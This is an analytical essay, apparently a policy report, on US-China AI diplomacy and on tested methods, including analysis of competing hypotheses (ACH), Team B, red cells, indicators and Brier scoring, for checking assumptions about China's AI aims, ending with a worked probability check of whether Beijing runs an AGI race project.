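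In the trade deal of January 2020, China promised to increase its purchases of American goods and services over two years by a total of $200 billion above 2017 levels. The economist Chad Bown found that it bought less than 60 per cent of the total it had committed to, and less than it had been buying before the trade war. The pandemic explains some of the shortfall. Because the deal set a number and a deadline, everyone could at least see that China had fallen short.

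China has been most reluctant on nuclear weapons. In July 2024 it suspended arms-control talks with Washington over American arms sales to Taiwan. That November, after months of resistance, Xi agreed with Joe Biden that humans, not AI, would decide on any use of nuclear weapons, as GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports. China gave up nothing it was known to want, so the agreement is little evidence of whether it would accept limits on something it does want.

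China also did not sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration that France launched on 9 November 2026. Ten AI companies signed it, none of them Chinese. But *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that only six countries signed, that the United States was not among them, and that the declaration sets no common risk limits. Bessent took part in the meeting without signing. Governments that would accept strict limits and governments that would accept none both did not sign, so China's absence is almost no evidence of whether it would accept limits.

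China has preferred to build its own institution. In July, 29 countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, and eight more joined soon after, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). No major Western democracy belongs to it, and its agenda is mostly training and computing for poorer countries. Some observers think China plans to set the world's standards before the UN can. Graylin agrees that this is the intention but thinks WAICO's work would fit well with the UN's. WAICO would show that China is willing to accept limits only if it adopted a rule that constrained Chinese developers, which it has not yet done.

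### What the talks have produced

The two governments agreed in May to begin official AI talks and held the first round in September, as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi visited Washington later that month, and the two sides agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's name for AI. The matching wording is good evidence that an agreement exists, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that nobody had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

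The next agreement is harder to confirm. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says only that the two countries should cooperate on AI risks and keep AI under human control, and does not mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the pledge would work. If a dispute arises in 2028, Americans may accuse China of breaking a promise that Beijing never published.

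### What Chinese writers assume about America

Chinese officials and state media make assumptions about Washington too. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026), a digest of Chinese commentary, reports that Beijing describes US chip controls as an attempt to preserve American technological dominance. On this view, the United States would keep the controls whatever China did.

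*From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026), published on the website of the party newspaper People's Daily, adds that Americans deliberately exaggerate the threat from Chinese AI. It draws on a *Wired* report that a group linked to the super PAC Leading the Future was offering influencers about $5,000 per TikTok video warning about Chinese AI. The article treats the videos, the annual US intelligence assessment, congressional hearings and CAISI's tests of DeepSeek as parts of one campaign running "from top to bottom".

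The payments are a good reason to distrust the videos, but the article gives no evidence that anyone in government directed them. In China the party can tell newspapers, companies and ministries to repeat the same message. The writer seems to assume America works the same way, which is mirror-imaging. But even the American AI industry is split over chip controls.

In 2018 Wang Jisi, who praised Campbell and Ratner's self-criticism, worried that the United States was becoming "increasingly unrecognizable and unpredictable", partly because of polarisation, unfilled posts and policy by tweet. If he is right, Chinese officials should expect American policy to swing back and forth, rather than the steady pressure that the containment theory predicts. The January decision to allow H200 sales, followed by the November rule, fits Wang's description better.

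But a Chinese official might see it differently. The November rule took effect on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Graylin's Chinese contacts were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep its agreements. They had some reason for doubt, because Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 even though international inspectors had repeatedly found Iran in compliance.

Chinese opinion varies. After the May summit, Fudan University (2026) judged the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. The belief that Washington will contain China whatever China does is about as untested as the belief that China will cheat on any agreement. Beijing has not offered a verifiable limit on its own AI in exchange for looser controls, so nobody knows whether Washington would agree.

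### The programme that Moscow built after signing

The Soviet Union once ran a huge and dangerous biological weapons programme while its officials held a false belief about the United States. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, partly because his advisers thought they added little for a country with nuclear weapons. In April 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and others signed a convention that banned developing or making them. The convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

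Soviet leaders then expanded their programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In the early 1970s they set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

Ken Alibek, who became deputy head of Biopreparat and moved to the United States in 1992, wrote in his memoir, *Biohazard*, that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon. They thought the Americans had merely hidden their work better. The FBI may have encouraged this belief. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former US diplomat, wrote in 2000 that American double agents had told Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its biological programme. Garthoff thought this deception had helped persuade the Soviets to expand their own.

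Historians disagree about how much the belief mattered. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's 2012 history of the programme describes pressure from inside the Soviet system. The biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov argued that genetic engineering would make new weapons possible, and military money offered a way to rebuild a science that Stalin's favourites had wrecked. That argument would have appealed to scientists and generals whatever the Americans were doing. Most of the files that could settle the question are still closed.

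Alibek's experience suggests that some people sincerely held the belief while others found it convenient. In December 1991 he toured American sites with a Soviet delegation and concluded that the United States had no offensive programme. By his account, military officers on the same trip went home and reported that it did.

The Americans had decided that germ weapons were of little use, and many officials seem to have assumed that Moscow would therefore have no great reason to cheat. So each side thought the other was like itself, and because the treaty had no inspections, neither learned it was wrong for almost twenty years.

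### How two beliefs keep each other alive

Suppose a government scores an outcome 4 if both countries limit their AI, 3 if it races while its rival holds back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while its rival races (the numbers are invented). If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, then holding back is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Holding back is better only if *p* is more than two-thirds.

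Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and Jervis used it in 1978 to explain how states that want peace can still end up in conflict. If each government thinks the other is 50 per cent likely to hold back, both will race, even though both would prefer mutual limits. Each will then see the other racing, as it feared.

Seeing China race to develop AI should do little to change American officials' beliefs about whether it would accept limits. Suppose they think it equally likely that China is willing, meaning it would accept limits if it trusted Washington, or unwilling, meaning it would always race. A willing China that distrusted Washington might still race 90 per cent of the time, so seeing China race should lower the officials' belief in a willing China only from 50 to 47 per cent. But if they forgot about the distrust, they might expect a willing China to race just 10 per cent of the time,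 and their belief would fall to 9 per cent. Chinese officials can make the same error about chip controls, by forgetting that the United States might impose them out of fear even if it had no wish to contain China.

The mistake would not matter if China preferred to race alone. If it scored that outcome at 5 instead of 3, racing would be better for it whatever the United States did, so reassurance would not help. The lack of a visible state project to reach AGI first is only weak evidence against a score that high, since China may be waiting for more chips.

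### Small steps that both sides could check

In May 1972, a month after signing the biological weapons convention, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for warships and aircraft operating near each other. Dangerous encounters became rarer, and the agreement outlasted the Soviet Union. The two countries trusted each other no more at sea than on biological weapons, but any captain could see whether the other ship had broken the rules, while the United States could not see inside a laboratory in Sverdlovsk.

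Graylin's contacts raised the naval agreement as a precedent for AI. But an AI accident inside a company is more like an accident in a laboratory than one on a ship, because the other side might not see it. The first steps should therefore be ones whose failure the other side would notice.

| Step | What would count as willingness | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The incident channel | Each side names an office and answers unannounced test calls | Calls go unanswered when relations are bad |
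| Military decisions | Beijing publishes the pledge that Bessent described | Beijing still has not published it a year later |
| A shared test | The Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAISI test the same open-weight model and publish their results | Either side withholds results that embarrass its own developers |
| A trial delisting | Washington takes one low-risk Chinese company off a trade blacklist, and Beijing lets outsiders test that company's next model before release | Beijing accepts the delisting and then blocks or delays the test |

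The channel is worth testing early. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. In September 2026 the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

Answering a telephone takes little effort, however, and China might do it even if it meant to cheat on everything else. The trial delisting is the most informative step because Beijing would have to open an unreleased model to foreigners. Sceptics told Graylin's side that Washington gives up far more than Beijing under such offers, since delisting hands over real capability in return for goodwill. Graylin replies that an arrangement is worth having if it improves on the present one and gives each side something new to check. That seems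 right for one low-risk company, because Washington could put it back on the list.

China's response would also depend on the subject of the proposal. Graylin expects Chinese officials to take little interest in proposals about AI escaping human control, but more in stopping criminals and terrorists from using AI for cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons. If Beijing rejected a proposal on loss of control, Americans should try one on criminal and terrorist misuse before concluding that China would accept no limits.

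Beijing could use the same trial to check its own assumption. If the trial went smoothly and Washington still refused to delist any other company, the containment theory would gain support. If one administration delisted the company and the next relisted it without giving a reason, that would look more like the unpredictable America Wang described.

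## Ways to test an assumption and how well they work

A government could test a belief about Beijing by taking a Chinese company off a blacklist and watching what happens. Governments can't run many experiments like that, so intelligence agencies teach their analysts easier ways to test a belief on paper. For decades hardly anyone checked whether these methods improve judgement. Researchers have now tested some of them, and scoring dated forecasts against what happened has the best record, while the best-known method of weighing evidence has done poorly.

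### Listing what has to be true

The CIA's primer divides a key assumptions check into four steps. Analysts write down their current conclusion, then list everything that must be true for it to hold, including unstated assumptions. They ask why each item must be true and whether it would still be true in other circumstances. Finally, they keep only the items the conclusion requires and note what information would undermine each one.

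The primer's example is the October 2002 sniper attacks around Washington. Many people assumed that the sniper was a white man with military training, acting alone and driving a white van. The killers were a black army veteran and a 17-year-old boy in a blue car, which police checked several times during the attacks and let go.

If officials had run this check in 2000 on the political case for letting China into the WTO, they would have listed the premise that the Communist Party would give way when richer citizens demanded a say in government. Anyone reading that list might have questioned the premise, because the party had used the army to crush pro-democracy protests in 1989.

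The check takes an hour or two and is worth doing, even though there is little experimental evidence for it. However, people can list only the assumptions they notice. The CIA's Iraq analysts could have listed many assumptions and still missed their assumption that Saddam's aims had not changed. At least one participant should therefore be someone who disagrees with the conclusion.

### Scoring evidence against every explanation

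Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is Heuer's method for comparing explanations. It has eight steps:

1. List the possible explanations, preferably with colleagues who see the matter differently.
2. List the evidence, including things one would expect to see but hasn't.
3. Draw a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, and mark whether each item is consistent with each explanation.
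4. Delete evidence that fits every explanation equally well, and reconsider the explanations.
5. Rank the explanations by the evidence against them. The one with the least against it is the most likely.
6. Check whether the ranking depends on one or two items that could be mistaken or planted.
7. Report how likely all the explanations are, including the losers.
8. Name future events that would change the ranking.

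In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer called the method of that name "a surprisingly effective, proven process", but he had not tested it in experiments. When colleagues suggested doing so in 2010, he asked whether common sense wasn't enough.

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports a test of this method, known as ACH, with 50 analysts in training at a British intelligence organisation. A random half took a half-day course in ACH. All 50 then judged which of four tribes a man from an imaginary region belonged to. They knew 12 things about him, such as his language, and how common each was in each tribe. They also knew that the Acanda made up 5 per cent of the population, the Bango 20, the Conda 30 and the Dengo 45. The correct probabilities were 46 per cent for Conda, 31 for Dengo, 15 for Bango and 8 for Acanda.

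| What the analysts did | Trained in ACH | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Used all 12 items of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered which evidence was most diagnostic | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how sensitive their conclusion was | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
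| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The trained analysts worked more thoroughly in some ways, but they were no more accurate. Neither group did much better than guessing, which would be right one time in four. The groups were small, so the result is compatible with training raising or lowering accuracy by 20 percentage points.

ACH failed partly because it has no step for starting probabilities, and the training seems to have distracted analysts from them. Comparing the puzzle's final probabilities with the population shares shows that the 12 items supported Conda and Acanda about equally. Conda was the right answer because it has six times as many people. An analyst who uses ACH to judge whether China has a secret AGI project could make the same mistake by not considering how often governments run secret projects of that size.

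Only 5 of the 25 trained analysts followed the central rule, which is to count only evidence against each explanation. The others also counted evidence in favour, which Dhami and colleagues think is better because it discards no evidence.

### Other trials and a simpler remedy

Martha Whitesmith, then a doctoral student at King's College London, tested the version of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) that Britain's Cabinet Office taught, using a scenario based on the real intelligence about Iraq's weapons. She looked for confirmation bias, which is favouring evidence for what one already believes, and for a tendency to give too much weight to the information that comes first or last. ACH made no statistically significant difference to the share of people who showed either bias. With 46 participants, the study had a good chance of detecting a large effect but a less than even chance of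 detecting a medium one.

An older American trial, *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004), had a slightly better result. ACH reduced confirmation bias, but only in people with no experience as analysts. Experienced analysts had shown less of it to begin with.

A critical review of the trials, which a reader annotated on the website Hypothesis (2024), concluded that none had shown an overall benefit. The evidence is thin. By the reader's count, only 69 of roughly 685 participants were intelligence professionals, and the rest were mostly Canadian citizens or people from Dutch and Belgian law faculties. The reader also suggests that Heuer's warnings may already have made analysts less biased, leaving little for ACH to correct. That is possible, but it would be a poor reason to keep teaching ACH.

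A stronger defence of ACH is that the tribe puzzle could not test whether it helps people think of more explanations, which is the hardest part of the job. The researchers supplied all four, whereas Jervis could find nobody who had thought of the true one before the Iraq war.

In 2018, Welton Chang and three colleagues, including Mandel and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, criticised such techniques more broadly, arguing that agencies treat each bias as if it had no opposite. Warning analysts about overconfidence may simply make them underconfident. They also argued that the techniques ignore noise, the random differences between judgements of the same evidence. ACH probably adds noise, because it never defines "consistent". One analyst may take it to mean that the evidence is likely if the explanation is true, and another that the explanation is likely given the evidence. In the tribe trial,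 only one of the 25 trained analysts applied the scoring rule the same way throughout.

Correcting and averaging the analysts' probabilities worked much better than the technique. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) used the probabilities that the same 50 analysts gave for the four tribes. Many analysts' figures didn't add up to 100 per cent. Correcting this and then averaging across analysts cut the error by 61 per cent. In an invented example, an analyst gives 50, 40, 30 and 20 per cent, which add up to 140. The simplest correction divides each by 1.4 to get 36, 29, 21 and 14. Averaging then helps because one person's overestimate partly cancels another's underestimate, but it can't remove an error that everyone shares.

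### Team B

Another approach is to give the evidence to people who disagree. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter accused American intelligence agencies of regularly underestimating how many missiles Moscow would deploy, as they had in the 1960s. Two years later George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, agreed to an experiment in which three outside panels, known together as Team B, would study the same secret material as the agencies' own analysts, Team A. One panel examined Soviet air defences, another examined missile accuracy, and the third, led by Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, examined Soviet aims.

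Pipes's panel criticized Team A for mirror-imaging, that is, for assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. The panel was right to raise this. But it then replaced that assumption with a more pessimistic one, that Moscow was working towards superiority and the ability to win a nuclear war, and interpreted the evidence about weapons in that light. It estimated that the Soviets would have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, when they had 235. It found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines by means other than sound, but suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one anyway. CIA analysts reasoned in much the same way 26 years later about whether Iraq was hiding weapons.

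The Senate Intelligence Committee reviewed the Team B exercise in 1978 and objected that the panel on Soviet aims represented only one segment of expert opinion. The format also rewarded debating skill. The outsiders included experienced officials and professors, while many of the analysts facing them were young, and one participant compared the meeting to a school football team playing professionals. In 1989 the CIA reviewed its own forecasts and found that since the mid-1970s it had nearly always overestimated how fast the Soviets would modernise their long-range nuclear forces, so Team B had pushed estimates up when they were already too high.

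Team B shows that a rival team can test an assumption badly if all its members already hold the opposite assumption. Organisers could have included people who thought Team A was too alarmed, and asked both sides for forecasts for specific dates. The bomber estimate was a forecast of this kind, so historians can check it, but the claim about Soviet aims is much harder to check.

Lieberthal (2009), in *Getting Analysis Right*, proposes a way to preserve disagreement that takes fewer resources. He found that the agencies' joint estimates often include only what everyone can accept. He would let analysts publish formal dissents, as Supreme Court judges do, and let those who agree with a conclusion for different reasons explain why. This would have made the State Department's dissent on Iraq's aluminium tubes harder to bury in a footnote.

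### Red cells

A red cell is a small team that argues as a rival would, or against the prevailing view in its own organisation. The Vatican did something similar from 1587, when it began appointing a "devil's advocate" to argue against each candidate for sainthood. The CIA set up its own Red Cell after the attacks of September 2001, and the British defence ministry's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2024) gives guidance on running such teams. There is much less evidence about how well red cells work than about ACH, partly because their job is to provoke thought rather than to be right every time.

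The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, publishes a Red Cell series modelled on the CIA's. In one article from the series, *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, Klaassen and McDonald (2026) challenge the assumption that the country with the strongest model will win. They argue that wide use of AI and public trust in it matter instead, and that China may be years ahead on both. They cite a survey in which 72 per cent of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32 per cent in the United States.

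This is a useful challenge, but a red cell's claims need checking as much as the claims it attacks. This one assumes that China is good at spreading technology, which Ding disputes, and cites China's many factory robots as part of the evidence. The authors put manufacturing workers at about 105 million in China and 13 million in the United States. Using the robot counts that CSIS reports, that works out to 19 robots for every 1,000 manufacturing workers in China and 30 in the United States. The authors say China has overtaken Germany and Japan in robot density, which presumably depends on a narrower count of workers.

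### Choosing indicators in advance

To use indicators, analysts list the events they would expect to see under each rival explanation. They review the lists regularly and shift their confidence towards the explanation whose events are happening.

Choosing indicators that can test an assumption is difficult. In the tribe trial, 18 of the trained analysts suggested a total of 68 indicators. Of these, 22 could have supported the analyst's conclusion and 19 could have counted against it, but the other 27 could have done either. An indicator like "more Chinese spending on AI" has this problem because almost every account of China's aims predicts it.

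A useful indicator needs a date, a threshold, and an estimate of how likely it would be if each explanation were true. It also has to come early enough to help. The only event that could have refuted the CIA's belief about the Shah came too late.

Publishing the indicators makes them harder to change afterwards, but Lieberthal found that analysts hedge when they expect an estimate to become public. A rival could also read the list and avoid or stage the events on it. Agencies could get most of the benefit by filing a sealed list with a congressional committee instead.

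### Keeping score

The simplest way to score a forecast is to take the probability someone gave, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The squared number is called a Brier score, and lower is better. Someone who gave an event an 80 per cent chance scores 0.04 if it happened and 0.64 if it didn't. Saying 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. Albright's "by no means inevitable" can't be scored because it doesn't give a probability.

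Tetlock collected over 80,000 probability forecasts from 284 political experts for his 2005 book. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, summarise the research as showing that foreign policy experts predict political events little better than well-informed lay people do, or than extending recent trends would. Experts do outperform novices on problems with clear cues, such as chess, but forecasting a foreign government's behaviour mostly lacks such cues.

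In 2011 IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began a four-year forecasting tournament. Tetlock's team recruited thousands of volunteers, gave some of them brief training in probability, and had some work in groups. It then averaged their forecasts, giving more weight to people with good records, and moved the average further from 50 per cent. This last step makes sense because each forecaster has only some of the relevant information. If ten people with different clues each say 70 per cent, the combined clues probably justify a higher figure. The team did so well that IARPA dropped the other teams after two years. The best 2 per cent of its forecasters, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, mostly continued to forecast well in later years, so their success was not just luck.

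US agencies have also run a prediction market in which analysts could bet on events and learn the results. Its record is hard to compare with that of ordinary reports because its participants were volunteers who liked forecasting and may have been better at it than other analysts.

Most tournament questions came due within a year. In Tetlock's earlier study, experts' accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead, and Rowen's first forecast was for 19 years ahead. The tournament therefore doesn't show that good forecasters could have told Clinton whether China would be democratic in 2015. They might have told him whether the party would extend village elections to townships by 2005, which would have been useful.

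### Do AI forecasters share our assumptions?

The best AI systems can now forecast about as well as professional forecasters. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published in December, compares ten professionals with the ten best AI systems on Metaculus, a forecasting site. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points a question, a statistical tie. Their lead was about 20 points in the spring of 2025.

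Governments could therefore ask hundreds of questions about China every week and get good answers cheaply. But a tie does not show that the AI systems reason independently of the professionals. If both wrongly assumed that Beijing would behave a certain way, both would lose the same points. The systems learned from much the same books and articles that the professionals read, and several of those sources rely on a few specialists for what they say about China's AI aims.

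Correlated errors can greatly reduce the benefit of averaging forecasts. If ten forecasters are each typically wrong by 10 percentage points and their errors are unrelated, their average will typically be wrong by about 3 points. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8, the average will typically be wrong by about 9 points, which is only slightly more accurate than a single forecaster.

Researchers could test whether AI systems share professionals' assumptions about China by checking whether both make the same mistakes on questions about it, and comparing that overlap with the overlap on, say, economic data. They could also put each question in English and in Chinese to models from the US and China. A big difference between the answers would reveal an assumption in one set of texts, but it wouldn't show which set was wrong, since Chinese-language text has its own problems. *China's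 Thickening Information Fog* (Victor, 2024) cites the political scientist Jennifer Pan's finding that the Chinese Communist Party mobilises state bodies to write social media posts that pass for ordinary people's opinions.

### What outsiders can still see

All these methods need evidence, and China is publishing less of it. Jonah Victor, a former senior China analyst at the Pentagon, cites a finding by MERICS, a Berlin think tank, that Chinese ministries published 88 per cent of their top-level policy documents in 2015 but 68 per cent in 2022. The documents Beijing withheld include the five-year plan on science and innovation, which would be one of the best places to look for an AGI programme.

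| Source | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* correspondents in China | 12 in 2008 | 2 by 2024 |
| American students in China | 15,000 a year in the early 2010s | 700 in 2023 |
| Main database of Chinese academic papers | Open to foreign subscribers | Blocked or limited in 2023, partly restored in 2024 |
| Court rulings | Widely published online | Only a fraction published from 2021 |

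The fall from 88 to 68 per cent means that the share of documents outsiders can't read nearly tripled, from 12 to 32 per cent. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Beijing has ordered an AGI project, then finds no published order. If ministries would publish such an order as often as any other top-level document, finding none should have lowered the estimate to 11 per cent in 2015 but only to 24 per cent in 2022. An order for a secret project would be less likely than average to be published, so finding none would be even weaker evidence against one.

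The secrecy is not evidence of a project, since it covers court rulings and youth unemployment as well as technology. Victor attributes it partly to Xi's concern with internal security and to a smaller circle making decisions. He also blames a cycle in which each government answers the other's restrictions with its own. Beijing limited American journalists' visas after Washington limited the number of journalists from Chinese state media. When two Washington think tanks used open Chinese sources to write about security risks, Beijing restricted those sources, and other China specialists criticised the think tanks for citing them.

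Conditions for studying China were far worse in the early 1960s, when neither the CIA nor Edgar Snow, an American journalist with unusual access to Mao's circle, foresaw the economic catastrophe that followed the Great Leap Forward. Much open material is still available, and Victor thinks US agencies almost certainly underuse it. He suggests archiving material before it disappears, deciding which indicators to monitor, and treating fragile open sources as carefully as agencies treat secret ones.

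Outsiders can test China's open-weight models directly, as the American and British testing centres did with DeepSeek's and Moonshot's, and can repeat the tests years later. The tests give good evidence of Chinese capabilities, but a model's weights don't show how many chips its developer has, what the developer has not released, or what officials want from it.

### A full check of one belief

The belief that the Chinese state is organising a project to reach AGI first is true only if Chinese leaders think that AGI is close enough to plan for and that being first matters. They must also have given someone the money or chips to try. The belief deserves a careful check because its most expensive use is to justify a similar American project.

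There are at least three explanations of what Beijing is doing:

- **Race.** The state is organising a project to reach AGI first.
- **Use.** The state wants AI throughout the economy and leaves AGI to companies.
- **Option.** The state is building the means to start a project later, but has not decided to.

Each figure in the next table is a rough judgement of how likely the evidence would be if that explanation were true. Readers can replace any they think are wrong.

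| Evidence up to December 2026 | Race | Use | Option |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Five-Year Plan says only that China will "explore" paths to AGI | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Beijing restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 chip | 20% | 50% | 40% |
| There is no visible pooling of computing power | 30% | 90% | 80% |
| The state ordered an emergency effort on chips | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| *Qiushi* warned of an intelligence explosion | 30% | 10% | 30% |

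Someone who starts by thinking Race, Use and Option equally likely multiplies the figures in each column and compares the products, which puts Race at about 7 per cent, Use at 22 and Option at 71. Someone who starts with Race at 60 per cent and the other two at 20 each ends with Race at about 18 per cent.

ACH recommends counting only the evidence against each explanation, which would give a less useful answer here. If an item counts as inconsistent with an explanation when its likelihood under that explanation is 30 per cent or less, Race has four items against it, and Use and Option tie for first place with one each. In the tribe trial, 20 of the 25 trained analysts produced ties.

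The result depends on some figures more than others. The H200 restriction and the emergency chip effort may both come from a desire for self-reliance, so including both could count the same evidence twice. Without the H200 item, the probability of Race rises to 13 per cent. A believer in Race might also say that a serious project would hide its computing power, which would make seeing no pooling 80 per cent likely under Race instead of 30. That change alone raises the probability of Race to 16 per cent, and both changes together raise it to 29. The two sides would then disagree mainly about whether China could hide a huge pool of chips, which satellite photographs and electricity records could help to settle.

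Three dated indicators would test the belief further. The percentages are again rough judgements.

| Date | Indicator | Chance if Race is true | Chance if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2027 | The government's annual report or budget sets a date or a sum of money for reaching AGI | 30% | 3% |
| 31 December 2027 | Officials reserve at least a quarter of national AI computing capacity for one or two developers | 50% | 5% |
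| 30 June 2028 | The state takes over or merges DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu or Alibaba's AI business | 40% | 10% |

A quarter of capacity would have been about 550 exaFLOPS in mid-2026. The takeover is weaker evidence than the others because Beijing might seize a company to control information.

The rule for revising the estimated probability that the project exists should be written down before March. For someone now at 7 per cent, either of the first two events alone would raise the estimate to about 42 per cent, which would justify an urgent investigation but not copying the project. Both would raise it to about 88 per cent, and officials should then plan on the basis that the project exists. If none of the three events happens, the estimate falls to about 2 per cent, or to 5 per cent for the person who began at 60, and officials should stop giving the belief as a reason for American policy.

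If Beijing stops publishing a document that an indicator depends on, that indicator is void and should not count as a "no". Anyone who expects a hidden project should say before March what a proper search for one would involve, and accept the result if the search finds nothing by June 2028.
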